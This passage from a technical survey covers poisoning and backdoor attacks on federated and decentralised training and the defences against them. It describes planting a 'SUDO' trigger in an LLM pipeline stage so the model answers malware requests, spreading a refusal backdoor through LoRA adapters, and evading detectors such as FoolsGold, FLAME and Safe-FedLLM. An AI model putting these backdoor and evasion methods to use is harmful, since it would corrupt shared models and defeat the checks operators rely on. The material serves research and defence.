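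Yuan and colleagues added the disturbances to the data digitally, without using a loudspeaker or printed pattern. They simulated physical conditions with random noise for sound, and with paper texture and ink bleeding for images. They also gave the program far more help than an outsider would have. It received the clients' inputs and a record of which parameters they had changed, and it was trained over 800 runs of 100 rounds each. Those runs total 80,000 rounds, whereas *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 500 to 10,000 as typical for training a whole model on phones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the attack might become much less effective without this feedback.

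The researchers did not observe any flipped bits on a federated server, although the abstract describes the attack as "effectively inducing bit flips on server DRAM". They tested one memory module separately, with equipment that sends commands directly to it, and found that a bit flipped after a neighbouring row had been opened about 240,000 times on average. They estimated how often a federated server would open the same row in 64 milliseconds by multiplying the largest number of updates the memory could receive in that time by the repeated update rate. The estimate exceeded 240,000 in four of eight cases.

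That calculation uses assumptions that strongly favor the attacker. The highest estimate, 518,000 openings for the image classifier, assumes that the server receives 888,000 updates in 64 milliseconds. The simulation had at most 50 clients, and a client normally sends one update per round. Even a round with 5,000 phones would supply less than 1% of those 888,000 updates, and the phones' updates would have to arrive almost simultaneously.

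The estimate also seems to leave out the positions of the values in each update. A client that sends only some of its changes has to tell the server which parameters they belong to. The classifier has 2.9 million parameters, so 0.05% of them is 1,450 values, and the figure of 888,000 updates fits one byte per value with no space for positions. Sending each position as a plain number would add 22 bits per value. That would make each update 3.75 times as large and cut the estimate from 518,000 to about 138,000, well below the average the module needed.

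Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a bit did flip, the attacker could not choose which one, and the effects would be unpredictable and perhaps temporary. They say a flip might give someone extra privileges on the server, but they do not demonstrate it. The protections they recommend include filters for disturbed inputs and memory that restores its charges more often, so that the interference has less time to build up.

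## Attackers who hold only part of the model

A client in standard federated learning receives the whole global model, and most of the attacks described so far depend on that. Some training systems instead divide the model, so a participant may hold only a few layers or be able to change only a small part of it. This limits what an attacker can see and do, but it can also leave the operator with nothing to compare a suspicious contribution against.

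### Different features of the same people

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same people. For example, a bank may know what a group of customers earn, while a shop knows what they buy. As *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each party runs its own network on its own data and sends the server a list of numbers summarising each person. The server holds the final layers, which turn the combined lists into a prediction. It then sends each party the gradient for that party's list, which the party uses to train its network. The server never averages the parties' networks, which may have different structures, so it cannot screen them with Krum or the median.

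A malicious party usually has no labels in this system, so it cannot mark a picture of a car as a bird. It must instead find out which samples already belong to the target class and attach its trigger to those.

In VILLAIN (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the attacker gets this information from the gradients. It starts with one person it knows to be in the target class. During training, it submits that person's list in place of someone else's and looks at the gradient the server returns. A small gradient suggests that the other person is in the target class too, because the server's prediction was about right, while a large one suggests a different class.

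Suppose the model predicts whether borrowers will default, and the substituted list leads it to predict a 90% chance of default. Under the usual loss function, the gradient for the output score is the predicted probability minus the true label, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. That gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the borrower defaulted and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 if not. The attacker receives these gradients multiplied by weights it cannot see, but the second is still nine times as large as the first in magnitude. The test should be less reliable when the other parties' lists strongly affect the prediction, since those lists still describe the real borrower.

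Once the attacker has found enough members of the target class, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to their lists, and the server's layers learn to associate the pattern with the class. Adding the pattern to anyone else's list later makes the model predict that class. The attacker must therefore still be supplying lists when the model is in use. It could already influence predictions then by sending false lists, so the backdoor probably matters most when the attacker's own data would otherwise have little effect on predictions.

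### Clients who can change only the last layers

In federated transfer learning, the server trains most of the network on public data and freezes it. Clients train only the last layers, which sort the frozen layers' output into classes. An attacker cannot train the frozen layers to detect a new pattern, so the trigger has to be something they already respond to.

Arazzi and colleagues designed an attack for this case that alters only a client's data. The attacker first uses Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image a network relies on, to decide where to put the trigger. It then adjusts the pixels there until an image with the trigger would train the network in nearly the same way as a genuine image of the target class:

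$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(\nabla W^{B},\, \nabla W^{T}\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $\nabla W^{B}$ is the gradient from the triggered image with the target label, and $\nabla W^{T}$ is the gradient from real images of the target class.

Arazzi and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 80% across nine image and text datasets, three of them medical, with a maximum of 96.7%. Some of the six defences they tried worked on particular datasets, but none worked on all nine. As with DPOT, some of this success may come from the trigger itself rather than from the poisoning.

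### One stage of a pipeline

Large language models often do not fit on one participant's computer. In pipeline training, each node holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next node. A node in the middle has access only to the numbers that pass between layers, not to the text that goes into or comes out of the model.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues say the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) is the first backdoor attack on such a pipeline. In a 2024 attack, a malicious node flipped the signs of the numbers it passed forward and sent noise back. That damaged the whole model, so an operator watching its performance would soon notice.

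The new attack works because groups that train a model this way usually start from a public one. Ersoy and colleagues used Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, and divided its 16 layers into four stages. The attacker held the second stage. The nodes were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance, and the attacker wanted it to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever the prompt included the word "SUDO".

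Before the joint training, the attacker downloads the public model and trains a surrogate, changing only the layers of its own stage. The surrogate learns to give harmful answers to dangerous requests that end in "SUDO" and safe answers to the rest. The attacker then subtracts the original stage from the trained one. During the joint training, it adds a tenth of this difference to its stage after every 25 steps:

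$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + 0.1\,\big(\theta_a^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_a^{\text{base}}\big)$$

If a parameter is 1.0 in the public model and 1.4 in the surrogate, each addition raises it by 0.04. The attacker stops after ten additions, which together add the full 0.4 on top of any change from the finance training.

The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that included the trigger. A model fine-tuned without the attack answered 20%, so the attack added about 74 percentage points. The error on the finance task hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests. The same training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole difference at the start, so adding it gradually made the backdoor harder to remove as well as less conspicuous.

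The attacker has to know the public model and which layers it will hold. If it does not know the layers, it can prepare a surrogate for every possible stage, which takes more work. Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model on one dataset and tried no defences except the safety training. The median and Krum would not help, because they need several versions of the same parameters and only one node held these layers. An operator could run several copies of the pipeline and compare the matching stages, but it would need more nodes, most of them honest.

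### Two small matrices

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by restricting how a model can change. The original weights stay fixed, and the change to each weight matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$\Delta W = AB$$

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, the two together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Clients in a federated system can therefore send $A$ and $B$ instead of the whole change to the matrix. In some systems, such as FedIT, the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages.

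That is not the same as averaging the clients' changes. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and two clients send (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each client's product is 0, so neither is asking for any change. But the averages are 1 and 1, and their product is 1. Written out for two clients, the server computes

$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+a_1b_2+a_2b_1}{4}$$

The last two terms multiply one client's $a$ by the other's $b$. Neither client submitted those products, so a server that checks submissions one at a time will miss them.

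### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, built an attack on systems of this kind and called it Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP). The attacker first fine-tunes a copy of the model on its own set of wrong answers, which gives it a target pair of matrices. In each round of federated training, its clients submit matrices that pull the two averages towards that pair as far as two limits allow:

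$$\lVert \Theta-\Theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert\le\delta,\qquad \lVert\Theta-\mu\rVert\le\gamma$$

Here $\Theta$ is either matrix, $\Theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the client's version from the previous round, and $\mu$ is the average that the server broadcast. The limits $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are meant to match the largest values among honest clients. The attacker cannot see those clients' matrices, so it has to estimate the limits from the broadcasts.

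In the experiments, two of ten clients were malicious and all ten took part in every round. The table compares the models' answers with and without the attack. BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so fluent text scores low.

| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Openly malicious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
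| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.4% → 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.1% → 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.3% → 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.0% → 0.7% |

The attack affected every model, but less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says BLEU fell by up to 14.5%, which matches the fall from 0.83 to 0.71 that the text reports for LLaMA-13B. However, the detailed results show that model's BLEU rising. The reported "833%" increase for LLaMA-7B is a rise from 0.8% to 7.6% on questions about geography and engineering. The paper also says the attack preserves fluency, but perplexity rose by more than half in four of the five models and more than tripled in ChatGLM-6B, so an operator who tracked it would have had a warning.

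GAP got past the three detectors that Dong and colleagues tried. A limit on the size of each matrix caught none of the malicious submissions, FoolsGold caught 1.2%, and a method that looks for unusual directions in the data caught none but flagged 13.65% of honest ones. The first result is unsurprising because GAP is designed to stay within such a limit.

These tests do not show that GAP depends on the blind spot. In the example with single numbers, each client's own product was harmless. But a GAP client pulls both matrices towards a malicious pair, much as a CollaPois client pulls towards a malicious model, so its own product should become malicious. A server that multiplied each client's matrices might detect this. Dong and colleagues recommend checking the product but did not test whether this would stop their attack.

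Checking each client's product would not be enough in general either, since both clients in the example would pass with a product of 0. The server would also have to compare the product of the averages (1) with the average of the products (0). But a difference would not prove an attack, because honest clients' matrices produce the same kind of cross terms.

### How a backdoor spreads without a server

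Organisations can also fine-tune a model together without a central server. Each organisation trains its own adapter (a pair of LoRA matrices for each layer), sends it to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. No organisation sees everyone's adapters.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how far one attacker's backdoor could spread in such a network, using 16 nodes with three neighbours each. The attacker put the word "BadMagic" into 15% of its training instructions and replaced their answers with a refusal, so that a backdoored model would decline any request containing the word. The attacker also ignored every adapter its neighbours sent.

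The honest nodes seemed unaffected for about twelve rounds. The attack success rate then climbed steeply, and by round 24 it averaged 78% over three runs at the worst-affected honest node, compared with about 5% without an attacker. Those runs used Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the rate at the worst-affected honest node reached 100%. None of the honest nodes had trained on a poisoned example.

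Simple averaging explains how one node can have so much influence. Suppose honest nodes start at 0, the attacker stays at 1, and local training has no effect. Each of the attacker's neighbours moves to 0.25 in the first round, because the attacker has a quarter of the weight in its average. The neighbours then pass part of this change on to other nodes. Since the attacker stays at 1 while the honest nodes keep averaging, they all eventually approach 1. In practice, honest training works against this pull, but the attacker still has a lasting advantage because it never averages in its neighbours' values.

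### CHORUS

The same researchers propose a defence called CHORUS, in which the nodes that receive an adapter test its behaviour and compare results. The nodes use two tests, and an adapter that fails either one is rejected.

For the first test, a node picks a random word, such as "Placid", and writes a prompt with three worked examples. Two are ordinary, and the third shows a refusal of an instruction containing "Placid". The prompt ends with a new request that also contains the word. An adapter that has learned to refuse on a trigger is far more likely than a clean adapter to copy this refusal, even though "Placid" is not the real trigger. Each receiver tries 30 such prompts, and the adapter fails if most of its receivers see refusals on more than 25% of their prompts.

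The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers prompt the adapter in a similar way, but with a helpful answer in the third example, and collect phrases that keep recurring in its output. They then measure how much more probable each phrase becomes when the prompt demonstrates it. A model that has never learned the phrase changes a lot, while one that has memorised it barely changes. Each receiver compares the suspect adapter with its own:

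$$r(y)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{received}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{own}}(y)}$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the average rise per token (a word or part of a word) in the log-probability of phrase $y$. For one refusal, $\Delta$ was 1.07 with the receiver's own adapter and −0.08 with the attacker's, a ratio of about −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase.

The table gives the average ASR at the attacker's three neighbours. Its last two columns give the share of honest adapters that each defence rejected. AlignIns flags updates whose signs or direction differ from the rest. Biswas and colleagues adapted it to work on a node's neighbours.

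| Model and data | ASR, no defence | ASR, AlignIns | ASR, CHORUS | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS detected the attacker's adapter every time. AlignIns kept the ASR just as low in three of the four settings, and its high average in the first setting comes from one run in which it failed to block the backdoor. Its larger fault is that it rejects many honest adapters, because with only three adapters to compare, one nearly always looks unusual enough to discard. Rejecting honest adapters reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, though it might reduce it more if each neighbour had knowledge that the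 others lacked.

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS only on backdoors that make a model refuse. The first test counts refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I cannot", so it would miss a backdoor that makes a model comply, like the one in the pipeline attack. The second test depends on the attacker using a fixed phrase. Its threshold is also close to the lowest ratio for an honest adapter, which was 0.110. CHORUS needs a majority of every node's neighbours to be honest, so a node with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. It also made training take three to four times as long.

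In one experiment, the attacker knew the words that honest nodes use in the first test and trained against them. By round 15, all three neighbours scored its adapter below the 25% threshold, and only the second test detected it. This was a single run, and the attacker did not try to evade the second test.

### Can a server recognise malicious low-rank updates?

A server that receives every client's matrices can check them for signs of harmful training without prompting the model. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier to do this. The classifier takes the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, scales them to a standard length so that only their direction counts, and outputs a probability that the client is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

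The malicious clients in this study trained as instructed, but on conversations in which a chatbot gives harmful answers. Each of the ten clients held 500 examples, and the server selected three clients per round. Tao and colleagues tried three versions of the defence. The first applies the classifier after each of a client's ten training steps, and the second applies it only to the final update. In the third, each client also trains a separate "shadow" adapter, which is used only for the check and never enters the global model. The table gives the range of results for Llama-3.1-8B across four pairs of datasets, with 20% to 50% of clients malicious.

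| Version | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every training step | 97.1–100% | 4.8–18.3% |
| Final update | 100% | 2.5–17.2% |
| Shadow adapter | 99.4–100% | 0–0.6% |

The shadow adapter also kept the model about as safe as it was without an attack, in a test on one pair of datasets with 30% of clients malicious. An automated judge rated 77.1% of the model's responses to harmful requests as safe, compared with 75.8% without any attack. Under attack, the figure was 20.6% with Multi-Krum and 14.8% with plain averaging.

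So the classifier can recognise clients that train normally on harmful text, at least when it has seen similar text before. It was trained on the same datasets as the clients, though on different samples, so it may partly have learned to tell those datasets apart. The percentages for final updates correspond to 60 updates per test, the number three clients a round would submit in 20 rounds.

An attacker who can alter its software would have several ways around the defence. The shadow adapter works best, but the client trains it on its own machine, so a malicious client could train the shadow on harmless text and the real adapter on harmful text. The classifier also uses only the first layer's $B$ matrices, so an attacker might keep those looking normal and put the harmful changes elsewhere. Tao and colleagues did not test crafted updates such as GAP's, or backdoors with a trigger.

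In the other two versions, the server stops updating each client's rating after round 20 of 100, because the classifier becomes less accurate as the global model changes. A client that behaved honestly until then would keep its good rating for the remaining 80 rounds, even if it then began to attack. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy. They also note that the classifier transfers poorly to other models, and that all clients must start from the same random matrices that the server used to train the classifier.

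## Defences that find and exclude malicious updates

Some defences try to identify malicious clients so that the server can discard their updates or give them less weight. Robust averaging, by contrast, limits how far any client can move the global model without identifying the malicious ones. Because the server has no access to clients' data, it must compare each client's update with other clients' updates, a trusted reference or the client's own past updates, or test the model the client submits. All of these methods need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

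### FoolsGold: clients that are too similar

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) studies attackers who join training under several identities, known as sybils. In one example, ten honest clients each held images of a single digit. Adding one malicious client that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 36% of 1s. With two such clients, which outnumbered the only honest client holding 1s, the figure rose to 96%.

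Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while sybils with a common goal send similar ones. The server gives each client a weight as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, because single updates are noisy.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between each pair of totals and notes each client's highest similarity to anyone else, $v_i$.
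3. If client $i$ resembles a client $j$ whose own highest similarity is greater, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This step, called pardoning, protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. It sets the weight $\alpha_i$ to 1 minus the client's highest remaining similarity, then rescales all the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the formula below, and cuts off anything outside that range.

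$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a parameter, set to 1 in the experiments. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest client is most similar to one of them, with a similarity of 0.5. Pardoning lowers the 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.26. The honest client then has a weight of 0.74 and each sybil has a weight of 0.05. The last two steps change these weights to 1 and 0.

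FoolsGold does not require an estimate of the number of attackers, and it works better against larger groups. It stopped 990 sybils attacking ten honest clients, whereas Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients. It did worst against a lone attacker, because it looks for clients whose updates resemble each other. In one such test, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with Multi-Krum, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at once.

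Sybils can also make their updates look different from one another. If two of them both want to submit (1, 0), one can add (0, 3) and the other subtract it. They then submit (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a similarity of −0.8 but still add up to (2, 0). This defeated FoolsGold when the server compared every parameter, but failed when the server compared only the tenth of the parameters with the most influence on predictions, because the noise was in parameters with little influence. Sybils can also wait, sending poisoned updates only when their totals are dissimilar enough. Fung and colleagues estimate that, with a strict limit on similarity, this takes at least ten sybils for every honest client that opposes them.

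Later tests suggest that FoolsGold's main assumption often fails. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FoolsGold with 20 clients, four of them malicious, all taking part in every round. On CIFAR10, the attack success rate (ASR) over three attacks averaged 0.5% with evenly shuffled data and 26% with non-IID data. FoolsGold's designers expected differences between honest clients to help, but in these tests the malicious clients also had different data from one another, which probably made their updates less alike.

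Comparing every pair of clients' models also takes a lot of computation and memory. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server needs enough memory to store all their models. A round with 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million pairs.

### FLAME: keeping the majority cluster

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, start from the ways in which a backdoored model can differ from honest ones. It may point in a different direction because the attacker poisoned much of its data or trained for longer. It may point in a similar direction but have moved much further, as in model replacement. A careful attacker can avoid both differences. FLAME therefore combines three measures:

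1. The server measures the angle between every pair of submitted models. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups those that point in similar directions, and the server discards every model outside a group containing more than half of the clients.
2. It measures how far each model has moved from the last global model, and shrinks any larger change to the median size. If the changes have sizes 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 8, it shrinks the last two to 1.1.
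3. It averages the remaining models and adds random noise, in proportion to that median, to disrupt any backdoor that got through.

Noise alone could remove a backdoor, but the amount required would badly damage accuracy on ordinary inputs. Filtering out the most harmful models first reduces the noise needed, and the filter does not have to catch every malicious model.

HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters itself. If the server instead always sorted models into two clusters, an attacker could exploit this by planting two very different backdoors, and the honest models would have to share a cluster with at least one of them.

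FLAME assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients. Even below that limit, its filter can fail when clients' data is skewed. If nine of 20 clients submit nearly identical malicious models and the 11 honest models are widely scattered, the tightest group of 11 might consist of the nine malicious models and two honest ones. Lian and colleagues describe how attackers can also get past the filter by coordinating. They shrink or rotate their individual updates while controlling the sum, so each update looks less suspicious but the combined effect remains.

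FLAME caught at least 99.8% of malicious updates in all 12 of Abacha and colleagues' main tests, but only 78% in Lian and colleagues' test on CIFAR10. One possible reason for the difference is that the malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data in the first study but only about 8% of each batch in the second, and lighter poisoning should make their models harder to tell from honest ones.

XFED succeeds against FLAME, but it is an untargeted attack, and Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues designed FLAME to stop backdoors. They expected servers to deal with untargeted attacks by testing the accuracy of submitted models.

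### FLTrust: comparison with root data

FLAME and FoolsGold have no independent evidence of what a good update looks like. Under FLTrust, the server trains on its own root data in every round and uses the resulting update, $\Delta_0$, as a reference. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$T_i=\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\big)$$

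The server rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the reference is (1, 0). Two honest clients submit (1.6, 1.2) and (0.6, −0.8). Their trust scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and rescaling changes the first update to (0.8, 0.6). If a malicious client submits (−30, 40), its similarity to the reference is −0.6, so its trust score is zero and the server ignores it. The weighted average of the honest updates is (0.71, 0).

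If the malicious client submits (30, 40) instead, its similarity is 0.6. The server shrinks the update to (0.6, 0.8) but still includes it in the average, which becomes (0.68, 0.24). The attacker cannot reverse training or dominate the average by sending a huge update, but it can still push the model sideways. Backdoors can exploit this because they do not need to oppose ordinary training.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients, but it needs trustworthy root data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that holding a clean dataset on the server contradicts the privacy-preserving purpose of federated learning and is difficult in practice. The privacy objection seems weak if the operator collects the data itself, since clients then reveal nothing. The dataset can also be small. Lian and colleagues gave FLTrust just 100 images, and it kept the attack success rate below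 3% on handwritten digits and clothing. It did less well on CIFAR10, but clean accuracy there was 86.5%, compared with 81.5% under FLAME.

A stronger, practical objection is that the root data may be unrepresentative. A company could easily label 100 photographs of common objects, but a small set of hospital scans might leave out rare diseases, and a set of typed sentences might leave out dialects. If learning a missing disease requires an update of (0, 1) while the reference is still (1, 0), a hospital that specialises in that disease gets a trust score of zero, the same as an attacker. Unrepresentative root data can also help attackers, as in XFED's test on shopping records.

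### FLDetector: consistency over time

FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent from round to round. An honest client trains on the same data each time, so its next update should follow roughly from its last one and from the change in the global model. The server predicts it as

$$\hat\Delta_{i,t}=\Delta_{i,t-1}+B_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

where $B_t$ is the server's estimate, from earlier rounds, of how updates change as the global model moves. For example, suppose updates to a parameter have been falling by 0.5 for every 1.0 that the parameter rises. If a client last submitted 0.30 and the parameter has since risen by 0.2, the server expects 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. An honest client might send 0.21, while an attacker who makes up a new update each round might send −0.40. The server averages these errors over several rounds, divides the clients into two groups and removes the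 group with the larger errors.

FLDetector should work best against attackers who keep changing what they send. A client that trains normally on a fixed set of poisoned data may be as predictable as an honest one, and PoisonedFL's fake clients push the model in the same direction throughout training. Like client momentum, FLDetector needs clients that take part repeatedly. Lian and colleagues found no test of it against backdoors split among several clients.

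### BackdoorIndicator: testing the submitted model

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model to give arbitrary labels to some images unlike anything in the normal data before sending it to clients. Honest training tends to make the model forget these labels. But a client that plants a backdoor also trains the model to give a fixed label to unusual inputs, which helps preserve the server's labels when they match the attacker's target. The server tests every returned model on its planted task and rejects those that still give the planted labels too often.

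Suppose the server labels ten strange images "bird". An honest client's model might still classify two of them as birds, while a model with a backdoor targeting "bird" might classify eight as birds. The server does not need to know the trigger or the target in advance. It needs some images, but these are easier to find than root data because they should not resemble the clients' data.

The method assumes that honest training erases the planted task and malicious training does not. An honest client with few examples might change the model too little to erase the task, and so be wrongly flagged. This could be one reason the defence flagged so many honest updates in Dao and colleagues' tests. An attacker might escape detection by training its model to forget strange images, or by using a trigger like DPOT's that requires little change to the model.

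### Stricter filters exclude more honest clients

Any filter that rejects unusual updates has to balance missed attackers (false negatives) against rejected honest clients (false positives). Suppose the server rejects every update more than 1.5 units from the average, and malicious updates are 1.6 units away. If the distances of honest updates are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the server catches every attacker and rejects about 5% of honest clients. If the clients' data become more varied and the standard deviation doubles, the same limit rejects about 20%. Raising the limit to about 2.0 would bring this back to 5%, but the malicious updates would then pass.

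A filter may reject the same honest clients in every round, as Krum did with clients that held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes. False positives also matter more when attackers are rare. If one of 1,000 selected phones is malicious, a filter with a false-positive rate of 5% rejects about 50 honest phones to catch it.

Abacha and colleagues measured both kinds of error. The table shows their results on CIFAR10 with non-IID data, when the malicious clients all used the full trigger. FedGrad looks for unusual gradients in the network's last layer, and FLShield has trusted participants test updates on data they have set aside.

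| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 90.1% | 99.7% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

FLAME's false-positive rate was between 31% and 32% on all four datasets, however varied the images were. Its rule for choosing a cluster probably explains this. With 20 clients, the smallest possible majority is 11. If FLAME keeps 11 of the 16 honest clients, it rejects the other five, or 31%.

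Abacha and colleagues blame FLAME's loss of accuracy on this excessive filtering, but that may be only part of the cause. On CIFAR100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, FLAME lowered accuracy by 13.0 points with non-IID data and by 11.5 points with evenly shuffled data. When clients' data are similar, excluding a third of the clients should do little harm, so the noise FLAME adds may account for much of the loss.

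### FedSurrogate

FedSurrogate tries to correct the filter's mistakes. The server first finds the five layers of the network in which clients' updates differ most in direction, which are assumed to contain the backdoor. It then clusters the clients using only those layers and treats the largest cluster as trusted and the other clients as suspect.

A second check compares each client's model with the average direction of training and combines the results over all past rounds. The server uses these scores to remove outliers from the trusted group and to clear suspected clients that were probably just unusual. Abacha and colleagues describe high scores as a sign of honesty, but under their formulas the server clears clients with low scores and removes those with high ones, so the description or the formulas must be wrong.

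The server replaces the five chosen layers in the model of each client that remains under suspicion with those of the most similar trusted client. It then includes the result in the average with a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for rescued clients and 1 for trusted ones. An honest client that the server wrongly flags therefore still contributes, but so does an attacker, who might be able to hide part of a backdoor in the layers that the server does not replace.

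The main experiments used four image datasets and three attacks (full triggers, split triggers and Neurotoxin). FedSurrogate kept the ASR below 2.1% in all 12 tests and flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest updates. Abacha and colleagues compare this false-positive rate with FLAME's 31% to 32%, because FLAME was the only other defence that consistently stopped the attacks. Their claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-positive rate in every test is not quite right. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR100, FoolsGold flagged only 1.0% of honest updates, compared with 7.9% for FedSurrogate, and caught 99.8% of malicious ones, compared with 98.8%. The comparison also leaves out FLTrust and BackdoorIndicator.

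These results come from the defence's designers, who also tested the defence against attacks adapted to evade it. In one, malicious clients trained an honest model too, and made each layer of the backdoored update point in nearly the same direction as the honest one. In another, they inserted only the backdoored layers that looked most like honest ones. The designers also tried a published attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. None of these attacks raised the ASR above 2.6%, but the published one raised the share of honest updates flagged on CIFAR10 to 16.4%.

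The defence failed before attackers reached a majority. On CIFAR10, the ASR stayed below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. The results may depend on careful tuning. Raising one threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the share of honest updates flagged on CIFAR10 from 24.7% to 3.7%, which is partly why the researchers chose 0.4. An operator could not measure that share without knowing which clients are malicious.

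### FAROS

FAROS adjusts the strictness of its filter in each round. It builds on an earlier defence called Scope, which exaggerates the largest entries of each update to make hidden backdoors easier to see. Scope raises the size of every entry to a fixed power while keeping its sign. With a power of 2, entries of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.01 and 0.81, so the larger is now 81 times the smaller instead of nine times. Hu and colleagues argue that a fixed power will sometimes be too high, so that honest clients with unusual data look malicious, and sometimes too low to expose a careful attacker. They set the power from the spread of the updates:

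$$\varphi_t=1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD_t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the highest power allowed, and $k$ controls how quickly the power falls as $D_t$ grows. The server uses a high power when updates are close together, which may indicate a careful attacker, and a power near 1 when they are widely spread. It then finds a small core of clients whose updates are most similar to everyone else's, averages their updates, and keeps a set number of updates closest to that average. Scope instead starts from a single client's update, which might be the wrong one.

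The tests used 200 clients with non-IID data, and the server selected 20 of them per round. FAROS assumes that most of the selected clients are honest. The table gives the ASR for two of the attacks from Bagdasaryan and colleagues and for an edge-case attack that keeps its updates small.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, model replacement | 65.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
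| CIFAR10, model replacement with a stealth penalty | 13.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR10, edge-case | 63.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Digits, model replacement | 95.7% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Digits, model replacement with a stealth penalty | 53.2% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Digits, edge-case | 88.4% | 16.1% | 3.8% |

These figures may not be reliable, because the paper's text and tables disagree. For the last row, the text gives an ASR of 6.12% for Scope and 5.78% for FAROS, which would shrink the advantage from 12 points to less than one. The edge-case result on CIFAR10 and the running time also differ between the text and tables. In a separate test against the edge-case attack, each of the two changes to Scope made it worse when used alone, but using both together improved it.

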